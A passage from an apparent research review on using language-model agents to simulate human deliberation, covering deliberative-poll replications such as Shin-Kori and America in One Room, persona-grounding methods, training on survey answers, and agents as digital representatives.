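A reader would not suspect these results from the transcripts. Jang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score GPT-6 Sol's debates using criteria from the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed to rate human deliberation. The judges scored each speech on how well it justified its position, whether it appealed to the common good, how respectful it was, and whether it responded to a specific earlier point (reciprocity). Reciprocity rose from 0.70 out of 1 in the first round to 0.94 in the third, and the number of distinct reasons each agent had given rose from 2.3 to 4.1.

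But rooms in which nobody changed side scored just as well. Their speeches averaged 1.98 out of 3 for justification, compared with 1.94 in rooms where 47% of agents moved, and they scored higher for respect and reciprocity. The sealed monologues scored at least as high as the debates on justification, common good and respect. (Reciprocity has no meaning when an agent speaks alone.)

Scores for respect and reciprocity depend only on what an agent writes. A speech that begins "I take the point about flood damage, but recycling creates more jobs" earns credit for both, whether or not the point about floods affected the agent's private answer. A person who replies carefully to an argument in a debate has usually at least considered it, but a model can produce the same reply without its answer depending on the argument.

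Small differences also mean little because raters disagreed about some of the scores. Agreement between two human annotators was only 0.19 on justification and 0.64 on respect, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-6 Sol gave its own debates 2.75 for justification, while the two outside judges gave them an average of 1.95.

### The Shin-Kori poll

Deliberative polls measure how people's views change when they discuss an issue under good conditions. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual design. Organizers survey a random sample of the public, then bring the participants together, usually for a weekend. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in moderated small groups and question experts who disagree. Afterwards, they answer the survey questions again in a confidential questionnaire.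 The group makes no joint decision, which limits the pressure to conform. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without taking part in the discussions.

South Korea held such a poll in 2017 on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, whose construction had stopped in July. VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors* reports four rounds of surveys, including phone interviews with 20,006 people. According to Participedia, a database of public participation projects, 478 people attended the orientation, received a 70-page sourcebook and met for a final session on October 13–15. Jung (2017) reported in *The Korea Times* that 59.5% of the 471 who voted favored resuming construction.

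Jang and colleagues built 498 agents per model from records of the first survey, chosen to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. Each agent's profile gave a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion on the reactors. The agents answered once, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favor of resuming construction among those who chose a side. For the last column, the researchers gave the reactors an invented name.

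| | First survey | After reading | After debate | After monologue | After debate, invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 37.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 30.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 20.3 |
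| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 43.2 |

The share of agents initially in favor ranged from 29 to 89% across models, and only Claude Haiku 5.5's share was statistically indistinguishable from the panel's. The agents did better on differences between groups. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than 5 points, the models identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. In the earlier policy survey, every model had matched fewer than half of the group differences. The Shin-Kori profiles included party affiliation, which the earlier ones lacked, and this may explain the improvement. The shares within each group were still wrong by an average of 10 to 32 points.

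All six models ended the debate with a majority for halting construction, although GPT-4.1-mini's was too small to distinguish from an even split. Four already had a majority after reading the summaries. The other two, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen 3.8 Flash, gained one during the debate, and both also gained one in the monologues.

The real panel's percentages were stable even though many of its members moved from undecided to a position. In the first survey, 35.8% of the panel was undecided, and only 3.3% remained so at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming construction rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting it from about 28% to 39%. When agents were given an undecided option, 11 to 67% of them chose it at first, depending on the model, and 0 to 27% chose it after the debate. A simulation that matched the 59% but started with hardly any undecided agents would still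 have missed most of this change.

Telling agents their respondent's real first answer moved the final shares to between 43 and 54%, closer to the panel's. This is weak evidence of better simulation, because the panel's decided members split in nearly the same proportions at the start and the end. Agents could therefore come close to the panel's final share by repeating the side they were given. Many did so, including between 88 and 100% of those whose own answer after reading the summaries had contradicted that side.

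Some of the mismatch may come from the simulation, which gave agents summaries of about 340 Korean characters for each side, with no moderators or experts to question. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) criticizes the real poll for its short deliberation time and lack of attention to people who lived near the plant. These flaws matter more if the poll is meant to reveal the best decision than if the aim is to predict what its participants would say.

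Jang and colleagues did not ask the models without personas for their view on the reactors, so it is unclear whether the majority for halting construction reflects a shift toward the models' default. Halting could be the default of all six models, or the summary against the reactors, which refers to Fukushima and nearby earthquakes, could be more persuasive to them. Asking each model the question without a persona, before and after the summaries, would help decide between these explanations.

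### Who appears to be speaking

To see why other agents had so little influence, the researchers gave each Shin-Kori agent a statement arguing against its current position and varied only the statement's label. The table shows the percentage of agents that switched sides.

| Model | Another participant | An expert | No label | The agent itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 18.1 | 33.5 | 74.5 | 92.6 |
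| GPT-6 Luna | 57.0 | 76.3 | 91.0 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 19.5 | 41.6 | 43.0 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 9.8 | 21.5 | 37.3 | 82.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18.7 | 14.7 | 36.1 | 80.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 11.2 | 16.3 | 42.4 | 84.9 |

The agents discounted experts as well as fellow participants, since a statement labeled as an expert's was always less effective than the same statement with no label. They nearly always followed statements attributed to themselves, even though they hadn't written them and the statements contradicted their last answer. This fits the other results. A debater's own speeches strongly influence its next answer and its opponents' speeches only weakly do, so it ends up with similar views whether it debates or speaks alone.

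All six models had learned that the real panel recommended resuming construction, so they may have been recalling the result rather than simulating the panel. The researchers tested this by giving the reactors an invented name. With that name, no model came more than 2 points closer to the panel's final figure, and three moved further away, so knowledge of the outcome doesn't explain the errors.

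Knowledge of the real result may even have made the models' errors smaller. In the first survey, support for resuming construction was lower under the invented name in five of the six models, and it fell from 51% to 34% in Claude Haiku 5.5. The real name might have led those models to draw on the result. The test is also incomplete, because a model could still recognize the case from the summaries, which included Fukushima, the Gyeongju earthquake and the exact costs.

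### America in One Room

America in One Room was a deliberative poll of 526 registered voters who met in Dallas in September 2019. Fishkin and colleagues report that the participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy over a long weekend, in groups of about 13. Another 844 people formed the control group. Before the event, Republicans and Democrats were extremely polarized on 26 of the 47 policy proposals. According to Stanford News (2021), the parties moved closer on 22 of these proposals, and the change was statistically significant on 19.

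In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) used the poll to test whether personas change their answers as people do. They gave each of 526 personas the party and 12 other attributes of a real participant. Each persona answered each question, then answered it again in a new prompt that began with balanced briefing material and did not include the earlier answer.

The main results come from five statements about "those people", which the human participants understood to mean supporters of the opposing party. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 10. After the event, the human average had fallen by 0.21, which the study treats as a fall in hostility. The average for GPT-5.1's personas rose by 0.50, an error the study calls reversal. The averages fell too far with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.04), Gemini 2.0 Flash (1.36) and Llama 3.3 70B (1.42), which it calls overshoot. DeepSeek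 V3's hardly moved (+0.02), which it calls rigidity.

The published averages understate how much people changed. Four of the statements are unfavorable, but one says the other side has good reasons, so a higher rating of it means less hostility. The averages don't correct for this, but the last row of the table does, by reversing the scores for that statement.

| Statement about "those people" | People | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
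|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| They believe untrue things | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
| They aren't thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
| They have good reasons, but there are better ones on the other side | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| They look out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |
| Published average | −0.21 | +0.50 | −1.36 |
| Average with the favorable item reversed | −0.62 | +0.53 | −1.31 |

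With this correction, GPT-5.1 still moves in the opposite direction from people. Gemini still overshoots, but its change falls from about 6.5 times the human change to about twice. Wali and Tayyab's estimate of five to seven times the human change for Gemini, Claude and Llama is probably too high for all three, though they don't publish the changes on each statement for Claude and Llama.

### Reversal in every party

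GPT-5.1's ratings rose for all three political groups, by 0.37 for Democrats, 0.41 for Republicans and 0.69 for Independents. A shift toward a Democratic-leaning default would not produce this pattern, because it should make Republican personas less critical of Democrats, and they became more critical. Stereotyping better explains the partisans' results, since a model that associates strong partisans with contempt for the other side could make both parties more hostile when the briefing makes politics more prominent.

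This explanation is less convincing for the Independents, who have no single opposing party but changed most. On the statement about not thinking clearly, Democratic and Republican personas became less hostile, but the Independents' increase of 1.16 made the overall average positive. The default might also be nonpartisan. If GPT-5.1 without a persona became more critical of "those people," whoever they are, after reading political briefings, every group could shift toward that default. Wali and Tayyab list a small test of Gemini without a persona but don't report its result, and they list no such test for GPT-5.1.

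The researchers also replaced the phrase "those people" with a party's name. GPT-5.1's partisans then became slightly more critical of the other party (+0.24) and much less critical of their own (−1.09), which fits a partisan stereotype. Gemini's became less critical of the other party (−0.34) and more critical of their own (+0.42). Higher ratings from Republicans for a statement like "Republicans just don't know enough" suggest bias against their own party, although the study describes Gemini's pattern as favoritism toward it.

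Naming the party also removed most of Gemini's overshoot. With the original wording, its simulated Democrats and Republicans had shifted by −1.49 and −1.59. A participant who had just discussed politics would know who "those people" were, but a model that receives each question separately lacks that context. Part of the measured error may therefore come from the unclear wording.

In another test, the researchers replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles about subjects such as pasta and chess, and ratings fell by 0.75 for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. GPT-5.1's reversal therefore requires political content. But these articles give no reason to be less hostile to a political party, so some of each model's change seems to come from having any long text before the question.

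### What a briefing can and can't test

The personas only read, whereas the people in Dallas spent a whole weekend together. Fishkin and colleagues note that in earlier deliberative polls, people who received only information changed their opinions little, if at all. DeepSeek V3's lack of change might therefore be close to how people would respond if they only read a briefing. Fishkin and colleagues also warn that information alone can make partisans more entrenched, but Wali and Tayyab cite a study of 52 issues and more than 10,000 people that found almost no such effect. Researchers would need to compare the personas with people who have only read the same material to tell whether GPT-5.1's reversal or DeepSeek's lack of change is an error.

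The comparison between models is also uneven. GPT-5.1 and Gemini answered as all 526 personas, on 72 and 20 questions respectively, but the other three models answered 20 questions as only 100 personas. Five statements about opponents are a narrow basis for general claims about how models revise opinions. On the 47 policy questions, GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from people only 26% of the time.

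A simulation could also match the group's average shift without reproducing how individuals changed. People's ratings of the five statements moved by an average of 2.1 points in either direction, but many of these changes cancelled out, so the group's average shifted much less. Only 24.5% of people's ratings moved by less than a point, compared with 48% of GPT-5.1's and 97% of DeepSeek's.

### Reasoning in citizens' assemblies

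The two deliberative polls test whether agents' opinions change as people's do. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) examines whether discussion aligns a group's reasons and policy preferences with each other. The study includes 1,980 runs with groups of five agents, using 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies and 11 configurations of models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. In two-thirds of the runs, the agents debated for two rounds, and in the rest they only repeated the survey.

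The main measure is the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI). Each participant rates a list of considerations, such as whether health care is affordable, and ranks a list of policies. For every pair of participants, the index compares their agreement on considerations with their agreement on policies:

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two kinds of agreement)

Agreement here is measured as a rank correlation, from −1 to 1. If two people's ratings of considerations correlate at 0.8 but their policy rankings correlate at only 0.2, the gap is 0.6 and their DRI is −0.2. If both correlations are −0.7, the gap is 0 and their DRI is 1. They disagree strongly on both, but their different conclusions correspond to their different reasons, so DRI can rise without consensus.

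In the human assemblies, DRI rose by an average of 0.099. In the agents' debates, it rose by about 0.029 when the prompt explained how to deliberate well, with a confidence interval that included zero. The largest gain came on a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and DRI fell on Swiss health care and on begging in Uppsala. On an automated measure of discourse quality, the agents' speeches scored 2.94 out of 4, about the same as the 2.98 for speeches from a human deliberative poll. This is consistent with Jang and colleagues' finding that good speeches are poor evidence of deliberation.

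The agents in these runs had no personas, so they started from the models' defaults and held similar views. Their survey answers were about a third as far apart as people's. Discussion brought the people slightly closer together and moved the agents slightly further apart. Mixing models from different companies raised the initial variety, but only to about half the human level.

Flechtner then tried personas based on real opinions. For each of three topics, software sorted assembly members into five clusters by their ratings before the assembly. A model described each cluster's values without mentioning demographic details such as age or sex, and each group of five agents included one persona from each cluster. The agents' initial answers were now further apart than people's (27.7 compared with 18.8), but their DRI did not improve. Their agreement on considerations rose by 0.066, close to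 the human increase of 0.077. Their agreement on policies barely changed (−0.008), while people's rose by 0.104.

Agreement on considerations rose while agreement on policies didn't, which Flechtner interprets as agents adjusting their values to fit their policy preferences. The averages don't establish that interpretation. The pilot was also small, with 60 debates on two models. The extra variety partly reflects the design, because each cluster received one of the five seats regardless of its size. On energy policy, a cluster of one person and a cluster of 14 each received one seat.

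The prompts may also have kept the agents from changing. They included an instruction for each persona to adopt its viewpoint "consistently in both survey responses and deliberation contributions". The survey after the debate also listed the agent's previous answers, and in Jang and colleagues' experiments a single line stating an earlier position stopped nearly all movement in some models. People who took the assembly surveys were not told to stay consistent. Repeating the pilot without that instruction or the list of earlier answers would show how much of the difference comes from the prompts.

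## Methods for keeping agents on their assigned views

Suppose a real Republican rates the seriousness of climate change at 4 out of 10 before a deliberative poll and 5 after it. The model's default rating is 8. One simulated version of him starts at 4 and shifts toward the default, ending at 7. Another starts at 4, restates that view in every speech and ends at 4. The second agent ends closer to the real man's 5, but it hasn't deliberated, because it would have ended at 4 whatever anyone said. A good method makes the agent change as the person it represents would. Researchers can check this only against answers that real people gave before and after a discussion.

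Most studies of remedies have tested something easier, which is whether an agent's answers match people's at a single moment.

### Changing the prompt

Wali and Tayyab measured how personas' answers changed after the America in One Room briefing, and found that no model's personas reacted as people had. Their standard prompt gave the briefing, then the question, then the persona description. They tried four changes to this procedure: adding other participants' responses after the briefing, asking for step-by-step reasoning, deleting the sentence that named the persona's party, and putting the persona first. The table shows the results for the five statements about "those people".

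| Change | Model | Statements on which personas moved the wrong way | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5.1 | 4 of 5 | +0.50 |
| Discussion | GPT-5.1 | 1 of 5 | +0.17 |
| None | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2 of 5 | 6.5 times the human change |
| Discussion | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 of 5 | 18 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 of 5 | 5.7 times |
| No party label | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 of 5 | 4.3 times |
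| Persona first | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 of 5 | 5.6 times |

No change fixed both the direction and the size. Discussion removed most of GPT-5.1's reversals but nearly tripled Gemini's overshoot, so a change that helps one model can make another worse.

The multiples are probably too high, because the published averages don't reverse-score the one favorable statement. If Gemini's answers to that statement changed as little as they did in the standard test, removing the party label would bring its overall change to about 1.5 times the human one, a much better result than the table suggests. But an agent with no stated party also has no obvious opponents, so it is unclear whom it is rating when asked about "those people".

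The effect of a party label also depends on the profile's other attributes. When Wali and Tayyab gave Gemini's Democratic profiles a Republican label and kept the other 12 attributes, the average fall in ratings grew from 1.49 to 1.87 points. Giving Republican profiles a Democratic label changed the fall much less, from 1.59 to 1.72.

A more elaborate prompt can separate what is stable about a person from how they react to a situation. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with three separate calls to the same model. The first call, which doesn't include the task, turns a participant's profile into scores for traits such as sensitivity to fairness. The second uses those scores to estimate the person's state in the situation, such as trust or inner conflict. The third produces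 an answer from that state alone.

They tested the method on two groups of classic experiments. The first tests how knowing the other player's choice affects cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. The second compares students' own comfort with campus drinking with how comfortable they think their peers are. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the published human results, the method scored between 0.82 and 0.88 across four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. It beat the best alternative prompt for each model by 0.035 to 0.099. Richer personas were not reliably better than none. With DeepSeek V3.2, a narrative life background scored 0.676, while giving no information about the participant scored 0.714.

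Those scores compare group results, so they don't show whether any individual was simulated well. The experiments date from 1992 and 1993, and the models' training data may have described them, although the other prompts had the same advantage. The tasks were single decisions and judgments. In a debate, the second call could run again after each speech, letting an agent react while its traits stayed fixed, but Deng and colleagues did not test this.

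### Interviews with real people

A model given only a demographic profile must infer nearly everything else about the person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, replaced much of that inference with the person's own words. They have since repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5.

Researchers recruited 1,052 US adults, who each spent about two hours telling an AI voice interviewer about their lives and their views on current issues. The participants also answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes) and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for money and took part in five experiments. The researchers then gave the model each person's interview, survey answers or both, and asked it to answer as that person. They withheld the questions being tested and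 removed those that overlapped substantially with the interview or with other survey questions.

The table shows how often the simulated answers to 150 survey questions matched the person's own answers. Qwen3.5-27B is an open model that the researchers also trained for the task.

| Source of the answer | Matches (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0 |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3 |
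| Opus 5.5, demographics | 60.4 |
| Opus 5.5, a paragraph the person wrote | 59.7 |
| Opus 5.5, other survey answers | 69.3 |
| Opus 5.5, interview | 69.4 |
| Opus 5.5, interview and survey answers | 72.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, interview and survey answers | 69.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after training, demographics | 62.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after training, interview and survey answers | 75.2 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5 |

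Using someone's demographics was hardly more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. The interview added 9 points, and the survey answers added another 3. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that the first version of the study reached about 85% with interviews and 70% with demographics, but those figures are relative to how consistently people answer the same questions themselves. On the same scale, the new results are 87% for interviews, 76% for demographics and 92% for interviews and surveys combined.

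Park and colleagues also tested for a shift toward the default. For 200 participants, they compared the simulated answers with the generic answers the model gave when it knew nothing about the person. When the model had only demographics, its answers matched the generic ones 75% of the time and the real person's 61%. When it had interviews and survey answers, they matched the generic ones 64% of the time and the person's 73%. Some of the matches with the generic answers are still correct, since many people hold the generic view.

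This default had almost no partisan direction. On 92 questions related to ideology, the demographic simulations leaned liberal by only 0.03 standard deviations. A persona can therefore become less distinct as it shifts toward the default without moving left.

The interviews helped less with behavior. In the economic games, simulations with interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.27 for demographics alone and 0.28 for predicting the average choice every time. Simulated people stayed closer to the most profitable choice than real people did.

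The agents also overreacted to the experiments. The simulated effects were a median of 8.2 times as large as the human ones for agents given demographics, and 4.9 times as large for agents given interviews and surveys. For deliberation, this result matters most, because a briefing or a debate is also meant to produce an effect. There were only five experiments, but an agent can evidently give a person's opinions quite accurately and still react far too strongly to an intervention.

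Interviews are also costly. Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. But researchers may not need the whole transcript. Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of it and still predicted 67.1% of the survey answers correctly.

### One real opinion

A simpler way to ground an agent is to tell it one thing the person it represents believes. Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Demographics*, used ratings that 564 Americans gave to 64 statements, on a six-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true". They sorted the statements into nine groups, such as beliefs about ghosts or about partisan issues, so that a person's answers within a group tended to go together. This is a simple *belief network*, a map of which opinions predict which others.

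Some agents received a real respondent's demographics and their rating of one statement, then rated other statements from the same group. For comparison, others received only the demographics, or the demographics and a rating of a statement from an unrelated group. The table gives the average error in points.

| Model | Demographics | Plus an unrelated opinion | Plus a related opinion | Partisan topics, demographics | Partisan topics, plus a related opinion |
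|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.70 | 1.67 | 1.34 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.29 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 2.16 | 1.60 | 1.45 | 1.32 |

Giving agents a related opinion reduced the error in all four models. An unrelated opinion didn't help, and it made Llama's answers worse. The agents weren't just copying the number they had been given. When the prompt stated the opinion both as a true claim and as the opposite false claim, GPT-3.5's error rose only from 1.34 to 1.41.

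Most of the gain came from topics that are rarely part of policy debates. On ghosts and other supernatural beliefs, GPT-3.5's error fell from 2.58 to 1.26. On partisan topics such as gun control and global warming, the four models' errors fell by only 0.02 to 0.13. One likely reason is that the demographic profile already included the person's political leaning, so adding a partisan opinion gave the model little new information. The method also needs at least one real answer for each group of topics, because an agent given someone's view on gun control still has to guess their view on ghosts.

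### Life stories written by base models

Some researchers avoid the assistant's default views by using base models, which haven't been trained to act as assistants. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, prompted base models with "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 first-person life stories. In their experience, post-trained models gave short and evasive answers to the same prompt. The researchers asked each persona demographic questions, matched the personas to real survey respondents with similar profiles, and asked the matched personas questions from three Pew Research Center surveys.

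Moon and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to compare the spread of the models' answers with that of people's. With Llama 3 70B, the life stories reduced the distance by 3–10% relative to the better of two demographic prompts. With Mixtral 8x22B, they reduced it on one survey but increased it on the other two, from 0.359 to 0.392 and from 0.237 to 0.320. Stories written to fit a given profile did better on the last survey, at 0.215. Moon and colleagues describe their method as consistently better, but these distances support that only for Llama. Even its best results were much further from people's answers than two random halves of the real sample were from each other (0.06 to 0.09).

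Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, made the life stories longer and more coherent. Base models answered open interview questions, and a second model rejected replies that contradicted earlier ones or drifted into irrelevant text. This produced about 40,000 stories. The researchers then tested whether the personas saw their own party and the opposing party as real partisans do, which is harder than stating a typical party opinion.

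When real Democrats and Republicans rated the same party on traits such as morality and intelligence, their averages differed by about 1.6 points. Five base models given a list of demographic questions and answers produced differences of 0.05 to 0.69. With long life stories, the differences rose to between 0.70 and 1.32, much closer to the real gap but still smaller. Some of the very small differences may have come from base models' tendency to answer multiple-choice questions almost at random.

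For comparison, Kang and colleagues built GPT-4o agents with an earlier method from Park's team, in which simulated experts first summarise the person. These agents came closest to the human averages for this question, at 1.26 and 1.49. But the partisan agents' answers varied only about half as much as people's, so they did not reproduce the range of human views even though their averages were close.

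In a test with Mistral Small, filtering out contradictions reduced the distance from human answers by 41% for Democratic personas and 54% for Republican ones. Longer stories also helped, which seems to contradict Bhattacharyya and colleagues' finding that added attributes make personas more alike. A coherent autobiography, unlike a list of attributes, shows how the facts of a life fit together, which could explain the difference. No experiment described here compares the two formats directly.

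The people in these stories are invented, so the method can at best reproduce a group's answers, not those of a particular citizen. The model's assumptions can also enter the stories, as they do whenever a model writes personas. Matching corrects the mix of ages, incomes and parties, but not how the model imagines a poor or conservative life. Moon and colleagues list changes of attitude as a topic for future work.

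### Training on survey answers

Training changes a model's weights, so it could shift the default views themselves. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on some participants' answers and tested it on others. Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2% when the model had interviews and survey answers, but a version trained with only demographics reached 62.2%. The trained model therefore still needed information about the person beyond demographics.

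This approach requires other people's answers to the exact questions being asked. Where those exist, a conventional statistical model is a strong alternative. Decision trees that used demographics and other survey answers got 72.6% right, almost the same as Opus 5.5 with interviews and surveys. Training also didn't fix predictions for the economic games, where the Qwen model predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

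*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that runs on a laptop and uses no interviews or individual training records. The model's error is the share of its answers that would have to change to match the real distribution. On new questions from surveys of a kind used in training, this was 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model and 5.6% for the national average. The model also got the direction of group differences right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the statistical model. Both gains are useful but modest, and a simulation could get most of the accuracy score by repeating the national average.

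Training aimed at one group can create errors elsewhere. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) compared three open models with World Values Survey respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States. They asked 63 demographic personas how important God is in their lives, from 1 to 10. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, the Polish model Bielik-11B answered 5 about 90% of the time. Of the survey respondents in that group, 37% answered 10.

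The researchers chose the five personas that each model represented worst and trained the model on answers that people matching those personas had given to other questions, using fewer than 1,200 examples. Bielik's error fell by 16.8%, and all five personas improved. These personas had been American, but the five that Bielik represented worst after training were all elderly and Chinese. With only one test question, we can't tell how often this happens, but it is a good reason to check every group after training, not only those the training was meant to help.

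When Taubenfeld and colleagues trained on one Republican agent's answers, the Democrat and default agents shifted too. In Xiao and colleagues' study, role-play training made the simulated populations less varied.

### Rewarding consistency

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to keep its persona over a long conversation, which survey training doesn't address. The model takes part in a dialogue as an assigned person, and after each turn another model scores its reply from 0 to 1 for consistency. One version of the score measures whether the reply fits the persona prompt, another whether it fits the persona's earlier replies, and a third whether the persona still answers questions about itself in the same way. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Abdulhai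 and colleagues report significantly less inconsistency than with ordinary prompting or with training on example dialogues.

The method needs no human ratings, which makes it easier to scale but also means that nothing in the reward reflects how people behave. Consistency is desirable for biographical facts, since a retired teacher from Ohio shouldn't become a nurse from Texas in round 5, but less so for opinions. If a persona opposes a carbon tax at first and then changes its mind after hearing a good argument, its new reply no longer fits its earlier ones, and a judge could lower the score. An agent trained this way could therefore learn never to change its mind.

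A better reward would require the facts of a person's life to stay fixed but allow their opinions to change. Even then, a judge model would need a standard for how much change is realistic. The same problem applies to restating an agent's position in its prompt, which stopped GPT-6 Sol's agents from changing sides at all. It also applies to any version of activation capping designed to hold a persona in place.

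### Mixing models in one group

Agents in a debate that all run on the same model share its default views, so running them on different models might keep the group from converging on one view. The results so far are only partly encouraging. Flechtner's mixed groups still started with only about half as much variety in their views as people have, and mixing GPT and Llama agents hardly shifted the neutral agent's views in Bandaru and colleagues' debates.

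Mixing models helps only if their errors differ, and debate can make those errors more alike. In the first survey of the Shin-Kori simulations by Jang and colleagues, support for resuming construction was far too high in some of the six models and far too low in others, so their average was 55%, close to the real panel's 57%. After the debates, support was too low in every model, and the average was 41%, compared with the panel's 59%. Averaging would therefore have cancelled most of the initial error but not the later one. However, each simulated group used only one model, and agents in a mixed group might behave differently because they would read other models' arguments.

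### Checking change against people

Wali and Tayyab propose a test for any of these remedies. Researchers first run a small deliberative poll on the topic and build a persona for each participant. They then give the personas the same briefing and compare their changes in view with the participants'. Researchers should reject a model that moves in the wrong direction on questions about identity. If a model moves in the right direction but too far, they can scale its changes down by the factor found in the small poll.

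That last step works only if the factor is stable, and the paper's results suggest that it isn't. Gemini's ratings fell 2.3 times as far as people's on the statement that opponents aren't thinking clearly. On the statement that opponents look out for their own interests, people's ratings fell and Gemini's rose, so no positive factor could correct Gemini's change.

The comparison can also show that agents change too little. On the policy questions from America in One Room, 33% of people's answers moved by less than a point on the 0-to-10 scale, compared with 50% to 76% of the five models' answers, depending on the model. Making these agents hold their positions more firmly would make them less like the participants, even if it completely stopped them from shifting toward the default.

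However, some of the change in people's answers is noise. Park and colleagues' participants answered about one survey question in five differently after two weeks, without deliberating in between. A fair test therefore also needs a control group, so that researchers don't mistake people's inconsistency for a change of mind and train their agents to reproduce it.

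## Uses of simulated deliberators

The harm caused by a shift toward the model's default views depends on how the simulated deliberators are used. A simulated public that is too inaccurate to forecast a vote may still help a charity find an objection it had overlooked. Researchers have proposed using simulated deliberators as stand-ins for absent members of a group, as advisers, as practice partners, and as a way to apply a society's values to decisions made by AI systems.

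### Representatives for absent people

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models to take a person's place in a group that writes a joint statement. In the original discussions, three to five people in the UK each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. A mediator model drafted a statement from their opinions, each person critiqued the draft, and the mediator revised it. The participants never saw one another's opinions or critiques.

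The agents replaced people only at the critique stage. Each agent received the question, the draft and the written opinion of the person it replaced, so it had to predict that person's reaction to a compromise but not their original position.

Jarrett and colleagues argue that a representative needn't copy the person word for word, since many differences in wording don't affect the result. Comparing single replies can also be too lenient, because small errors may build up over several rounds. They judge a representative by the outcome instead:

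gap = difference between the expected payoff when the person takes part and when the agent does

Here the payoff is how strongly the person would agree with the final statement. If Anna would rate the statement 6 out of 7 whether she or her agent wrote the critique, the gap is 0, even if the two critiques share no sentences. The formal definition takes the largest gap across all the decision procedures and payoff measures considered.

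The data came from 1,662 discussions with 2,290 people, and the tests used people and questions outside the training set. One participant accepted a mandatory wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive wealthy people out of the country. A trained model with 30 billion parameters generated a response with the same point. Without the training, that model generated text questioning whether the tax was needed at all, and the response from a much smaller trained model only praised the draft.

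When trained agents wrote the critiques, people's predicted agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all, even when agents replaced the whole group. Untrained agents lowered it significantly. These predictions came from another model, and no participant confirmed them. When a further model compared the final statements, replacing one person made little difference whichever agent took their place, probably because the mediator tends to ignore outlying critiques. An agent that represents a dissenter poorly can therefore pass a test based on outcomes if the procedure would have ignored the dissenter's objections anyway.

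Jarrett and colleagues intend their agents for simulation, such as trying out a decision procedure before people use it. They do not propose replacing the people accountable for a decision.

### Panels that advise a user

*Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024) presents a software library for building panels of agents that comment on a user's draft or suggest ideas. A company could use such a panel to look for parts of a work-from-home policy that will worry its employees. The library can base each agent on a real respondent to the American National Election Studies, a nationally representative survey. The user decides which agents see one another's answers.

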